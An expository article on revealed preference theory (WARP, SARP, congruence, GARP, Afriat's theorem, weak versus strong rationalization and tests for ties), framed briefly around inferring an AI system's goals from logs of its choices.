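# Testing whether observed choices fit a goal when choices and options are only partly observed

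## Choices, menus and preferences: the basic tests

Revealed preference theory is a branch of economics that uses an agent's choices to infer the ranking of options that may lie behind them. The agent can be a shopper, a voter, a committee or a machine. The basic test is whether all the recorded choices could have come from an agent that always picks a best available option according to a single ranking. Paul Samuelson began the theory in 1938 with consumers facing prices, and later economists extended it to options of any kind.

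The classical tests assume that the observer knows every option the agent had and every option it would have been content to take. Real records are seldom that complete. For example, a till receipt lists the item bought but omits an equally good one left on the shelf.

People who want to know what goal an AI system pursues often have little evidence except its behaviour. A log of that behaviour typically records one answer or action per situation, without listing the alternatives. It helps to know what would count as such a log fitting a goal before inferring one from it.

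### Menus and rankings

A menu is the set of options available in one choice situation. A record covers some menus, usually far from all of them. The choice set for a menu contains every option the agent would be willing to pick from it. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, allows a choice set to contain several options. Until the discussion of gaps below, the recorded choice from a menu is the whole choice set unless stated otherwise.

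A preference is a complete and transitive ranking. A ranking is complete if, for any x and y, either x is at least as good as y, or y is at least as good as x, or both, in which case they tie. It is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z. A strict ranking is a preference without ties. A preference need not be sensible. Border imagines someone with a great fear of odd numbers who ranks $2 above $1,001 and $1,001 above $1, and whose choices are still rational in the technical sense.

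A preference explains a record if the options chosen from each menu are among the best on that menu. Weak rationalization requires only this, while strong rationalization also requires the choices to include every best option.

All the tests rest on the inference that if an agent chooses x when it could have chosen y, it presumably likes x at least as much. Option x is *directly revealed preferred* to y if the agent chose x from a menu that also contained y. This revealed preference is *strict* if the agent did not also choose y from that menu.

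### The weak axiom and the missing menu

Samuelson (1938) wanted a theory of the consumer based only on purchases, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in Bossert and Suzumura 2009, *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*). Under his weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when a second is affordable never buys the second when the first is affordable. In the general setting of menus and choice sets, WARP requires that if x is directly revealed preferred to y, then y is not strictly directly revealed preferred to x. So if the agent has ever chosen x with y available, it must also choose x whenever it chooses y from a menu containing both. Border counts four ways to read Samuelson's wording when choice sets can contain several options, and considers this one the most common. All four are equivalent when the agent picks exactly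 one option per menu.

*Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2024) revisits Luce and Raiffa's example of a diner who violates WARP. The diner chooses chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak tartare, but steak tartare when the menu also includes frog legs. No ranking of the three dishes produces both choices. The choices are still reasonable, because frog legs on the menu suggest a good kitchen, where raw beef is more likely to be good. A WARP violation refutes a fixed ranking of the options *as the observer has described them*, but the choices may still fit a goal.

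Suppose the record covers three menus of two options each. From {x,y} the agent chooses x, from {y,z} it chooses y, and from {x,z} it chooses z. This three-pair cycle satisfies WARP because the axiom restricts choices only when two options appear together on more than one menu, and here each pair appears once. Yet no preference explains the record, because it would have to put x above y, y above z and z above x.

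WARP does not rule out the cycle because the menu {x,y,z} is missing. If the agent also chose from that menu, any choice would violate WARP. Choosing x would conflict with the earlier choice of z over x, choosing y with that of x over y, and choosing z with that of y over z. Choosing two or all three of the options would also violate WARP, since each was rejected when paired with another option on the menu.

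WARP is enough to guarantee a preference that strongly rationalizes the record if the record includes every two-option and every three-option menu, with or without larger ones. Kenneth Arrow proved the result in 1959 for an agent observed on all finite menus, and Amartya Sen pointed out in 1971 that pairs and triples suffice. Alva and Doğan (2021), in *Choice and Market Design*, prove transitivity by putting three options on one menu. Suppose x is directly revealed preferred to y, and y to z, and consider the choice from {x,y,z}. If the agent chooses z, WARP requires it to choose y too, and if it chooses y, WARP requires it to choose x too. Since the agent chooses something, it must choose x with z available, so x is directly revealed preferred to z. Completeness follows from the two-option menus. Finally, an option revealed at least as good as everything else on a menu must be in the choice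 set, because the agent chose something there and WARP rules out rejecting this option for it.

On a full set of menus, WARP guarantees both that the pairwise choices form a ranking and that this ranking accounts for the choices from larger menus. Schenone shows that either can fail alone, so knowing only that WARP failed does not tell us which one did. One of his agents chooses apples over bananas, kiwis and dates, treats bananas and kiwis as equal, and puts both above dates. These comparisons form a ranking, but it does not account for the agent's choice of apples and dates from all four fruits. Another agent chooses Amsterdam over Brussels for a holiday, but would accept either option when choosing between Brussels and Korea or between Amsterdam and Korea. From all three, it would accept Amsterdam or Korea. Its pairwise comparisons account for that choice, but they are not transitive and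 so do not form a ranking.

Full coverage requires many observations, since twenty options make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. For consumer purchases it is impossible, because shoppers choose from budgets and never from bare pairs of bundles. Border concludes that theorems requiring every finite menu are useless for testing real data. Sen argued that if WARP is an axiom about how the agent chooses, there is no reason to assume it only for observed menus, and that once it holds for all menus, transitivity follows. This is a fair theoretical point, but it doesn't help a tester, who would have to assume that unobserved choices satisfy WARP when that is in dispute.

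### Chains of choices: SARP and congruence

Hendrik Houthakker closed the hole in 1950 by extending Samuelson's idea from pairs to chains of any length. Samuelson restated the condition as the strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP): strict direct revealed preferences never form a cycle. There is no list of options x₁, x₂, …, xₙ in which each is strictly directly revealed preferred to the next and xₙ is strictly directly revealed preferred to x₁. The three-pair cycle is exactly such a list, so it fails. (Bossert and Suzumura's version also forbids a weak step from closing a chain of strict ones. With one pick per menu the two versions agree.)

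Houthakker showed that consumer demand obeying his axiom comes from an ordinal utility function, a numerical scale that only ranks options. The programme was meant to eliminate utility, so Bossert and Suzumura say one might regard this result as a "pathetic collapse", though they add that it should have been expected. They also report that whether the longer chains matter for consumers depends on the number of goods. Rose proved in 1958 that WARP and SARP are equivalent with two goods, and Gale showed in 1960 that this equivalence fails with three.

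SARP works well when the agent picks one option per menu, but it can miss a contradiction that involves ties. Suppose the agent accepts either option from {x,y}, either from {y,z}, but only x from {x,z}. The only strict revealed preference is x over z, so there is no strict cycle and SARP holds. WARP also holds. But a preference that explains these choices would have to rank x equal to y, y equal to z, and x above z, which violates transitivity.

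Richter (1966), in *Revealed Preference Theory*, gave a condition that rules this out. An option x is *indirectly revealed preferred* to y if a chain of direct revealed preferences, weak or strict, leads from x to y. Congruence requires that if x is directly or indirectly revealed preferred to y, and the agent chooses y from a menu that also contains x, then it chooses x from that menu too. WARP is the same condition limited to direct revealed preference. In the example with ties, z is revealed preferred to y and y to x, so z is indirectly revealed preferred to x. The agent chose x from {x,z}, so congruence requires it to choose z as well, which it did not.

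Provided the agent chooses something from every recorded menu, congruence holds exactly when some preference strongly rationalizes the record. Richter needed no assumption about which menus the record includes. It is easy to show that a record with such a preference satisfies congruence. If a chain makes x at least as good as y, and y is a best option on a menu containing x, then x is a best option too. For the converse, the chains give a transitive relation that may leave some pairs uncompared. A theorem that Szpilrajn published in 1930 allows the missing comparisons to be filled in without overturning any strict ones. When each choice set contains exactly one option, congruence and SARP are the same test.

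### Purchases and GARP

Sydney Afriat (1967) studied the data that economists actually have, a finite list of prices, each with the bundle the consumer bought. The menu is every bundle that cost no more than the one bought. The purchase shows one best bundle but not whether others were just as good, so Afriat asked for weak rationalization. This requirement alone tests nothing, because a consumer indifferent between all bundles could have made any purchases, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

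Local non-satiation is the extra assumption that gives the test content. It means that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is a better one, which is true for a consumer who always wants more of some good. If a bundle was strictly cheaper than the one bought, the consumer could have afforded a slightly better bundle than that one, so the cheaper bundle must be strictly worse than the purchase.

A bundle xₜ, bought at prices pₜ, is revealed preferred to a bundle xₛ if xₛ would have cost no more at those prices (pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ), and strictly revealed preferred if xₛ would have cost less (pₜ·xₛ < pₜ·xₜ). The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any chain of purchases in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. Varian (1982) introduced the name in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, which showed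 how to test data, recover preferences and forecast demand without assuming any particular formula for utility. GARP is equivalent to Afriat's earlier condition, "cyclical consistency", as Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016) note in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*.

GARP allows a consumer to be indifferent between different bundles, while SARP does not. Suppose that at prices (1,1) a consumer buys 3 units of the first good and 1 of the second. On another day, at the same prices, the consumer buys 1 of the first and 3 of the second. Each bundle costs 4. These choices violate SARP because the consumer chose each bundle when the other was affordable. They satisfy GARP because neither bundle was cheaper than the other, so the consumer may be indifferent between them.

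At prices (2,1), an agent buys the bundle (3,1) for 7, when (1,3) would have cost 5. At prices (1,2), the same agent buys (1,3) for 7, when (3,1) would have cost 5. Each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, so the choices violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how severe the violation is. Both times, the agent bought more of whichever good was more expensive. If the agent had made the two purchases the other way round, each would have cost 5 and the alternative 7. Because each alternative would have cost more than the agent spent, the choices would have revealed no preference between the bundles, and GARP would have held.

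Afriat's theorem says that GARP holds exactly when a locally non-satiated preference explains the purchases, and exactly when there are numbers uₜ and positive weights λₜ such that, for every pair of observations s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

The uₜ act as utility levels for the bundles bought. In the two-purchase example, the inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible with positive weights. For longer records, linear programming can determine whether the inequalities have a solution with positive weights.

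The less obvious half of the theorem is that any record that passes GARP can be explained by a utility function that is continuous, strictly increasing and concave (roughly, extra units add less and less). So a finite list of purchases can refute the claim that the buyer maximizes a locally non-satiated preference, but if it does not, it cannot refute continuity or concavity either.

### Gaps in the record

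Suppose a record has just two entries, x chosen from {x,y} and y chosen from {x,y,z}. If each pick is the whole choice set, WARP fails and no preference explains the record. But someone with a consistent preference could still produce such a record in at least three ways.

The agent may regard x and y as equally good, and have taken one on the first occasion and the other on the second. The observer does not see which other options the agent would have accepted each time. Border suggests that in a laboratory, the experimenter can ask people to strike out the options they reject and treat the rest as the choice set. This cannot be done with purchases and ballots.

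The observer may also have the menu wrong. Perhaps x had sold out by the second occasion, so the agent actually chose from {y,z}. This is the problem of unseen options, where the observer does not know exactly what was available.

The agent may also have overlooked x even though it was on the longer menu. In economics, an agent's consideration set is the set of options it takes into account. An accurate stock list would show whether x was available, but not whether the agent noticed it.

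Here, "partial observability" means that the observer's record leaves out acceptable picks, options, or features of options. Machine-learning researchers use the phrase for an agent that cannot see the full state of its environment, such as a robot whose camera does not reach round a corner. Either can occur without the other. A chess program has the entire board as input, but the record of its games shows only one move per position and omits other moves it scored as equal. A poker player cannot see the other hands, but may still leave a complete record of which bets were open and which were acceptable. Overlooked options come closest to fitting both senses, because the agent itself misses them. They interfere with the test because the observer does not know which options the agent overlooked.

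## Must a choice include every best option?

An agent that maximizes a preference must pick a best option but need not pick every one, and often it cannot, because it can take only one of two options that tie. Whether a recorded choice must include every best option therefore depends on whether the observer recorded all the options the agent would have accepted or only the one it took. Economists have used both kinds of record since the 1960s, with a different test for each. A record of single picks cannot be used to test whether the agent maximizes a preference unless the observer assumes or knows something more.

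### Two standards for explaining a record

Write A for a menu, c(A) for the recorded choice from it, and x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y". A preference *strongly rationalizes* the record if, for every recorded menu A,

c(A) = {x in A : x ≽ y for every y in A}.

It *weakly rationalizes* the record if, for every recorded menu A,

c(A) ⊆ {x in A : x ≽ y for every y in A}.

In both cases, the set on the right contains the best options on the menu. The labels "weak" and "strong" follow *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017). Nishimura and colleagues call the same two standards "rationalization" and "strict rationalization". Under the strong standard, an option's absence from c(A) shows that it is worse than the options in c(A), but its absence shows nothing under the weak standard.

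In the earlier record, x is chosen from {x,y} and y is chosen from {x,y,z}. If each pick includes every best option, the first entry makes x strictly better than y and the second makes y strictly better than x, so no preference explains the record. If each pick is just one of the best options, the entries imply only that x ≽ y, y ≽ x and y ≽ z. A preference that ranks x and y equal, with z below them, then explains the record. If the observer also rules out ties, x ≽ y and y ≽ x become strict and contradict each other, so again no preference explains the record.

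### Richter's test and Afriat's

*A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2014) observes that nearly all work on non-random choice follows either Richter or Afriat, and that the two lines of work have had little influence on each other. Richter's congruence condition tests for strong rationalization, so the observer must know every option the person would choose from each menu. Afriat's approach uses GARP to test for weak rationalization, so one observed purchase per budget is enough.

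Afriat could also conclude that the utility function is continuous and strictly increasing, because he dealt only with bundles of divisible goods. For an arbitrary list of options, "continuous" and "increasing" have no meaning until someone specifies which options are close together and which contain more.

GARP and congruence can give different results for the same purchases. Suppose a consumer buys the bundle (3,1,0) at prices (1,1,1) and the bundle (1,3,0) at prices (1,1,2). Both bundles cost 4 on both occasions, so neither was ever cheaper and the purchases satisfy GARP. But if each purchase is the consumer's whole choice set, congruence fails. The first purchase reveals (3,1,0) preferred to (1,3,0), so the consumer should also have been willing to buy (3,1,0) on the second occasion.

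This disagreement can arise only when different bundles cost exactly the same. Nishimura and colleagues consider the gap between the two conditions negligible in practice, because data sets that satisfy GARP almost never contain such a coincidence. Menus of separate options have no prices to make such coincidences rare, so the choice of standard matters a great deal for them.

### Total indifference explains every record

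Without further restrictions, every record has a weak rationalization. Let ≽ rank all options as equal. This ranking is complete and transitive because x ≽ y holds for every pair. On any menu A, every option is at least as good as all the others, so the set of best options is A itself. Since c(A) is a subset of A, the ranking weakly rationalizes the record.

The proof holds for any number of menus and however erratic the picks are, so collecting more picks of the same kind does not help. Asking for a utility function instead of a ranking does not help either, because a constant function also fits any picks.

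Nishimura and colleagues give an example where this is a practical obstacle. A policymaker chooses among positions on several issues, and the observer knows nothing about the policymaker's views. The observer can't assume that more is better on each issue, because the policymaker's ideal position may be somewhere in the middle. There is then nothing to test unless the observer sees all of the acceptable positions, in which case congruence is still a real test.

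### What restores content

Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2017) point out in *General revealed preference theory* that searching for a utility function that fits a record can never show that none fits, because there are infinitely many utility functions and ruling out any finite number of them leaves others untested. A usable test therefore has to refer only to the observations.

The test separates two kinds of evidence. x R y means the observer has evidence that x is at least as good as y, and x P y means the evidence shows that x is strictly better. Some preference agrees with all the evidence exactly when no cycle of these comparisons contains a P, because such a cycle would make an option strictly better than itself. If there is no such cycle, the chains of comparisons form a partial ranking, which can be extended to a complete one by Szpilrajn's theorem.

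Congruence, SARP and GARP all have this form but differ in what counts as a strict comparison (P). Under the weak standard, a pick shows only that the chosen option is at least as good as the other available options (R), never that it is strictly better, so no cycle can violate the condition. To test the goal, the observer needs another source of strict comparisons.

Ruling out ties is the simplest way to get strict comparisons, because it turns every R between different options into a P. Each menu then has exactly one best option, so the weak and strong standards coincide, and SARP is the test for single picks. For purchases, it is enough to assume that every budget has exactly one best bundle. This assumption is milder because the consumer may still be indifferent between bundles that are not best on the same budget. Matzkin and Richter (1991) and Lee and Wong (2005), whose results Dziewulski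 and colleagues survey, showed that SARP is the exact test of it too. But an observer who rules out ties will reject an agent that has them, like the consumer who bought both (3,1) and (1,3) at prices (1,1).

Afriat's approach allows ties and gets its strict comparisons from local non-satiation, which makes any cheaper bundle worse than the purchase. This assumption can fail when goods come only in whole units, as an example from Dziewulski and colleagues shows. At prices (3,2) a consumer buys one unit of the first good, and at prices (2,3) one unit of the second, spending 3 each time. Each time the consumer could have bought the other good for 2, so the choices violate GARP. But the consumer may simply want as many units as possible. On both occasions 3 was enough for only one unit in total, so either good was a best choice.

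The consumer in this example maximizes utility but wastes money. Polisson and Quah (2013) showed that GARP becomes valid again if the consumer can also spend money on some divisible good and always wants more of it, even when the observer never sees those purchases. The consumer could then spend any saving on more of the divisible good, and so would not pay 3 for something no better than what 2 would buy.

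The observer may also know that a particular option was not among the best, perhaps because the agent refused it when free to accept it along with the others. Each refusal gives a P between the chosen option and the refused one. The strong standard amounts to knowing this about every unchosen option on every menu. Knowing it about only some of them can be enough to show that the choices don't fit a goal, but only if it completes a cycle. The table applies each source of strict comparisons to the record with x chosen from {x,y} and y chosen from {x,y,z}.

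| What the observer assumes or knows | Strict comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each pick is the whole choice set | x over y; y over x and z | Fails |
| Each pick is one of the best options | None | Passes |
| There are no ties | x over y; y over x and z | Fails |
| Any agent would rank z above x | z over x | Fails |
| Any agent would rank y above z | y over z | Passes |
| The agent refused x from the longer menu | y over x | Fails |
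| The agent refused z from the longer menu | y over z | Passes |

In the fourth row, neither pick looks wrong by itself, because the agent never picked x when z was available. But together the picks imply that x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, which contradicts the assumption that z is better than x.

### Why purchases cannot refute concavity

Purchases that pass GARP are always consistent with a concave utility function, but only because Afriat used the weak standard. A utility function is concave if a mixture of two bundles always has at least the corresponding average of their utilities. Concavity seems a substantial claim about a consumer, since it rules out a taste for extremes.

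The proof builds a concave function that fits the purchases, using the utility levels uₜ and positive weights λₜ from Afriat's inequalities. Dziewulski and colleagues find these numbers one bundle at a time. They start with the bundles to which no other is strictly revealed preferred, counting indirect comparisons, and work down. At each step they set the utility level low enough, and the weight high enough, to satisfy the inequalities involving the bundles they have already dealt with. They then define

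U(x) = minₜ {uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)}.

Each expression in the braces is a linear function that increases with every good, so their minimum, U, is continuous, strictly increasing and concave. U also explains the purchases, because no affordable bundle had higher utility than the one the consumer bought. If a bundle y was affordable when the consumer bought xₜ, then pₜ·(y − xₜ) is at most zero, so U(y) is at most uₜ. Afriat's inequalities make every expression in the braces at least uₜ when x is xₜ, so U(xₜ) is at least uₜ and therefore at least U(y).

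For example, suppose a consumer buys (1,3) at prices (2,1) and (3,1) at prices (1,2), spending 5 each time. Setting both utility levels to 0 and both weights to 1 satisfies the inequalities. For a bundle with a units of the first good and b of the second, the formula gives

U(a,b) = min{2a + b − 5, a + 2b − 5}.

At prices (2,1) the consumer can afford only bundles with 2a + b ≤ 5, so utility cannot exceed 0, the utility of the purchase (1,3). But every other bundle on the line segment from (0,5) to (1⅔,1⅔) also costs 5 and has utility 0. The function fits the record by giving many bundles the consumer never bought the same utility as the purchase, which the weak standard permits.

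The standard matters when testing whether a consumer's utility is concave. Suppose the utility from a units of one good and b of another is a² + b², which is not concave. When prices differ, this consumer spends the whole budget on the cheaper good, as does a consumer with the concave utility a + b. When prices are equal, the first consumer would spend everything on either good but would not mix them, while the second would accept any way of spending the whole budget. If the observer sees only one purchase from each budget, the first consumer's choices therefore always fit the second consumer's utility too. If the observer could see whole choice sets, a single budget with equal prices would refute concavity, because under a concave utility a choice set that includes both extremes would also include the mixtures.

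Purchases cannot refute concavity, but that is no reason to believe it holds. Nishimura and colleagues discuss consumers who buy claims that pay out in different states of the world. Assuming concavity here excludes some preferences for risk, so an observer who assumes it may draw false conclusions about what the consumer prefers.

### Putting both approaches in one framework

To treat Richter and Afriat together, Nishimura and colleagues describe a record by all the choice sets consistent with what the observer saw. In the two-entry example, the choice set for {x,y} contains x, so it is {x} or {x,y}. The choice set for {x,y,z} contains y, so it is {y}, {x,y}, {y,z} or {x,y,z}. This gives eight possible pairs of choice sets. Richter's observer knows that the picks are exhaustive, so the only possible pair is {x} and {y}.

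A record has a weak rationalization exactly when at least one candidate has a strong one. Two of the eight candidates do. In both, the agent would accept either x or y from {x,y}. From {x,y,z}, it would accept either x or y in one candidate and any of the three options in the other.

The same framework can describe an observer who learns only that the agent has committed to choosing from some part of each menu. The candidates are then all the choice sets within that part.

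The framework also uses a *dominance order*, a list of comparisons that the observer assumes for any agent. In Richter's setting, the list only compares each option with itself. In Afriat's, one bundle dominates another if it contains at least as much of every good, and strictly dominates it if it also contains more of some good. The preference that explains the record must respect these comparisons, including the strict ones.

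Two conditions then generalize congruence and GARP. *Monotone congruence* applies to the set of candidates. Consider chains in which each step is either a direct revealed preference or a dominance comparison. At least one candidate must satisfy two requirements:

- If a chain leads from x to y, and the agent chooses y from a menu containing x, then it also chooses x from that menu.
- If a chain leads from x to y, then y does not strictly dominate x.

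*Generalized cyclical consistency* applies directly to the observed picks. No pick may be strictly dominated by another option on its own menu. Also, if menus can be arranged in a loop so that each pick either appears on the next menu or is dominated by something on it, then nothing on the next menu may strictly dominate the pick. For budgets of divisible goods, this is the same as GARP, because a bundle that costs less than the budget is strictly dominated by an affordable bundle with slightly more in it.

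Nishimura and colleagues prove that the picks satisfy generalized cyclical consistency exactly when the set of all candidates containing them satisfies monotone congruence. Both hold exactly when a preference that respects the dominance order weakly rationalizes the record. The proof again uses Szpilrajn's theorem to complete the ranking given by the chains. The resulting preference makes an unchosen option best on a recorded menu only when the record and the dominance order require it. For instance, if a consumer buys two different bundles at the same prices and total cost, this preference can make only those two best, whereas a concave utility would also make every mixture of them best.

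This makes weak tests possible well beyond shopping, provided there is a suitable dominance order. Suppose two states of the world are equally likely, and a consumer buys claims that pay 2 in the first state and 1 in the second. At prices (2,1), these cost 5. For the same money, the consumer could have bought claims that pay 1 in the first state and 3 in the second, which give an even chance of 1 or 3 instead of 1 or 2. If the observer assumes that consumers prefer better odds of larger payouts, this one purchase fails the test, whereas GARP can never reject a single purchase. For the policymaker, the observer might use a certain group's known preferences as the dominance order and test whether the policymaker always sides with that group.

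### Unseen comparisons and observed absences

Total indifference fits every record of single picks because such a record never shows that one option is not at least as good as another. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010), in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, based a general account of falsifiability on the difference between not observing a relation and observing its absence. Their formal language for data has one symbol, R, for "is at least as good as" and another, which can be written N, for "is not at least as good as". The data may lack x R y simply because nobody observed that comparison, but they include x N y only if the observer saw that x is not at least as good as y.

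A finite set of observations falsifies a theory if no case consistent with the theory contains them all. Some theories make claims that no finite data could refute. Chambers and colleagues prove that *all* of a theory's claims are open to refutation exactly when axioms of one particular form can express the theory:

for all x₁, …, xₙ, it is not the case that F₁ and F₂ and … and Fₘ,

where each F is a simple statement that could appear in the data. Such an axiom prohibits a combination of observations. Transitivity has this form: for all x, y and z, it is not the case that x R y, y R z and x N z. So does completeness, which prohibits x N y together with y N x. The claim that every pair of options stands in either R or N does not have this form. No finite data could refute it, since a missing comparison may be one that nobody has looked at yet.

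Without N, an observer cannot state the prohibition that expresses transitivity. Chambers and colleagues show that the theory of complete and transitive preference then has no empirical content, because a ranking in which all options tie fits any set of R comparisons. They note that this result may look surprising but restates the familiar fact about total indifference.

Their result corrects a common reading of Karl Popper, that any claim about all cases is falsifiable. Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, contrasted "all swans are white", which a single observation can refute, with "there is a non-white swan", which no finite search can. But an observer can refute "all swans are white" only if they can record that a swan is not white. Similarly, an observer who can record only R cannot refute the claim that every option is at least as good as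 every other.

The published version, *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (2014), defines a theory's empirical content as the least restrictive theory that is observationally equivalent to it. By that definition, Afriat's theorem shows that maximizing a concave, increasing utility function has the same empirical content as maximizing a preference, for demand data in which the consumer always spends the whole budget.

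Chambers and colleagues also show that two hypotheses can have more content together than separately, but only if at least one of them includes some claim that data cannot refute. This explains how an assumption such as "more is better" can make the weak standard testable. Purchases cannot refute the claim that a consumer has some preference and always picks one of its best options. They also cannot refute the claim that the consumer prefers more to less, if the consumer need not act on that preference. Together, the two claims imply GARP, which two purchases can refute.

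### When each reading is right

The strong reading uses more of the evidence and needs no assumption about which options are better, which makes it valuable where people's tastes legitimately differ. *Preference Identification* gives the example of allocating school places, where a dominance order would require everyone to agree on a ranking of the schools. The strong reading is correct if the agent could name every acceptable option and did so, or if the observer has good reason to think that the unchosen options were worse, for instance because ties are implausible. Without such grounds, the observer is assuming that the agent rejected every option it did not name.

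Assuming that a choice includes every best option can be misleading when an agent has many ties. Suppose an agent is indifferent between three options and picks one at random from each of the three pairs and from the full set. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 equally likely patterns of picks. Only six match a strict ranking, one for each way of ordering the three options. An observer who assumed each pick was the only best option would therefore call this agent inconsistent three times out of four, although every pick was one of its best options.

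The weak reading avoids this error, and it is the right one whenever the agent had to take a single option, as in most purchases and many experiments. Chambers and colleagues note that an experimenter who promises to give people the option they prefer typically requires them to select just one. When someone then picks x from {x,y}, the experimenter cannot tell whether the person prefers x or is indifferent without some other way of detecting ties.

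The weak reading is informative only if the observer can defend some strict comparisons. This is usually easy when consumers buy divisible goods, because the observer can assume that more is better. If the options have no agreed order, the observer has to find out what the agent would refuse or argue that the agent is never indifferent between options. Otherwise, any pattern of choices will pass the test.

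## Telling a tie from a preference

After an agent picks x from {x,y}, an observer can test whether it would also have accepted y by offering the menu again, letting the agent select several options, slightly improving one option, or letting the agent postpone the decision. Each method assumes something about how an agent behaves when it prefers neither option. The agent may also have no ranking of the two, which is different from ranking them equally and requires a separate test.

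### Repeating the choice

An agent that ranks two options equally may pick one today and the other tomorrow, so the observer can offer the same menu many times and count every option the agent ever picks as acceptable. This assumes that the agent's tastes stay the same, that it does not always break ties the same way, and that it never picks by mistake.

Even then, no finite number of repetitions proves that an unpicked option is unacceptable. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Is The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference Falsifiable?* describes a consumer who picks y over x in 1,000 trials and may still pick x on the 1,001st, which would refute the claim that x is unacceptable. Because a violation of WARP requires the agent to have rejected something, repetition alone never proves a violation.

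Repetition can still provide statistical evidence. If the agent takes x with probability p on each trial, independently, the chance that it never takes x in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = ½, that chance is about 1 in 1,000 after ten trials. For p = 1/100, it is still 37% after a hundred trials. If an agent always breaks ties in favour of the first option listed, as some language models do, repetition will never reveal the tie unless the observer changes the order. The options may also change between trials, since bread today and bread tomorrow are, strictly speaking, different goods.

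Switching between options doesn't prove a tie either. In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) ask whether there is a preference under which the options an agent sometimes picks from each menu are exactly the best ones on that menu. An agent that picks x and y equally often, and always picks either of them over z, passes this test, and a tie between x and y is the natural explanation. But an agent that picks x over y 99 times in 100 also passes, although it more plausibly prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake or has a change of mood. Any agent that picks each option on every menu at least some of the time passes too, because the test ignores how often it picks each one. An observer who discards rare picks as errors has to choose a cut-off frequency, which then determines what counts as a tie.

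### Letting the agent select several options

Asking the agent to name every acceptable option is quicker, but an agent that is indifferent between x and y gains nothing by naming both. In *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, Elias Bouacida (2021) adds a small payment for each option selected. The agent selects as many options as it likes and receives one of its selections, drawn at random with equal probability. If it selects k of the m options on the menu, it also receives a bonus of (k/m)ε, where ε is a small sum of money.

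Suppose the menu is {x,y} and x is worth d more to the agent than y. Selecting both instead of x alone raises the bonus by ε/2, but half the time the agent gets y, which costs it d/2 on average. If it cares only about the average, it adds y whenever d is less than ε. The bonus therefore brings in every tied option, but it may also bring in slightly worse ones. Without a bonus, the agent selects only best options but may leave some out. If c₀(A) is the selection without a bonus and c_ε(A) the selection with one, the choice set c(A) lies between them:

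c₀(A) ⊆ c(A) ⊆ c_ε(A).

When the two selections coincide, the observer knows the whole choice set. When they differ, a preference may still fit between them, as in this example from Bouacida:

| Menu | Selected without bonus | Selected with bonus | Best if x and z tie above y |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x,y} | x | x, y | x |
| {x,z} | x, z | x, z | x, z |
| {y,z} | z | z | z |
| {x,y,z} | x | x, y, z | x, z |

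Both sets of selections violate WARP. Without the bonus, the agent accepts z alongside x from the pair but not from the full menu. With the bonus, it accepts y alongside z from the full menu but not from the pair. Yet the preference in the last column is compatible with both sets.

The method assumes that the agent judges a set of options by the options in it and does not value the random draw itself. This assumption can fail when the options are bets. Suppose one bet pays €1 if it rains, another pays €1 if it stays dry, and a third option pays €1/3 for certain. Someone who dislikes unknown odds may prefer the certain payment to either bet. But a random draw between the two bets gives an even chance of €1 whatever the weather, so the same person may select both bets and leave out the certain payment, even though it is the option they like best.

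Bouacida tried the method in a Paris laboratory in 2017 and 2018. Participants chose among four paid tasks: adding numbers, correcting spelling, remembering letters and copying letters. They faced all 11 menus of two or more tasks, once without a bonus and once with a bonus ε of one cent. At the end they spent three minutes on a task drawn from their selections. A group of 51 people also picked exactly one task from each menu.

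Of the 180 people in the main analysis, 18% selected the same tasks with and without the bonus on every menu. Another 40% made selections that gave usable bounds. The other 42% selected some task without the bonus but dropped it when the bonus was available. The method cannot explain this pattern, though most of these people showed it on only one or two menus.

Ties were common, even among people who had practised the tasks before choosing. Among people whose selections satisfied WARP, an average of 1.65 of the six pairs of tasks tied without the bonus and 2.89 with it. The second figure may include some slight preferences that one cent could override.

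Letting people report ties did not, by itself, make them look more consistent. WARP held for 57% of those who had to pick one task, with each pick read as the whole choice set, compared with 44% of selections without the bonus and 40% with it. It held for 97% of people whose two sets of selections coincided on all 11 menus, but people who answered that consistently would be expected to be consistent in other ways too. Bouacida considers the results with the one-cent bonus more representative.

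### Ties and incomparability

Two options are *incomparable* for an agent if it ranks neither at least as good as the other. Danan points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that choices no longer reveal preference in a straightforward way once the observer stops assuming that the agent's ranking is complete. An agent that has to choose from {x,y} will take one of them whether the two options tie or it cannot compare them.

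The small-improvement test can tell the two cases apart. Let x⁺ be a slightly better version of x and y⁺ a slightly better version of y, for instance the same item with a dollar off. If x and y tie, transitivity makes x⁺ better than y and y⁺ better than x, so either improvement should settle the choice. If the agent prefers x by a wide margin, it takes x over y⁺ and x⁺ over y. But if it is willing to take x over y⁺, and also y over x⁺, no complete and transitive ranking can explain its choices:

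x ≽ y⁺ ≻ y ≽ x⁺ ≻ x.

This chain would make x strictly better than itself. So the agent fails the consistency test, even though it may never have chosen an option it ranks below another on the menu. The failure rules out a complete ranking, but the agent may still have an incomplete one.

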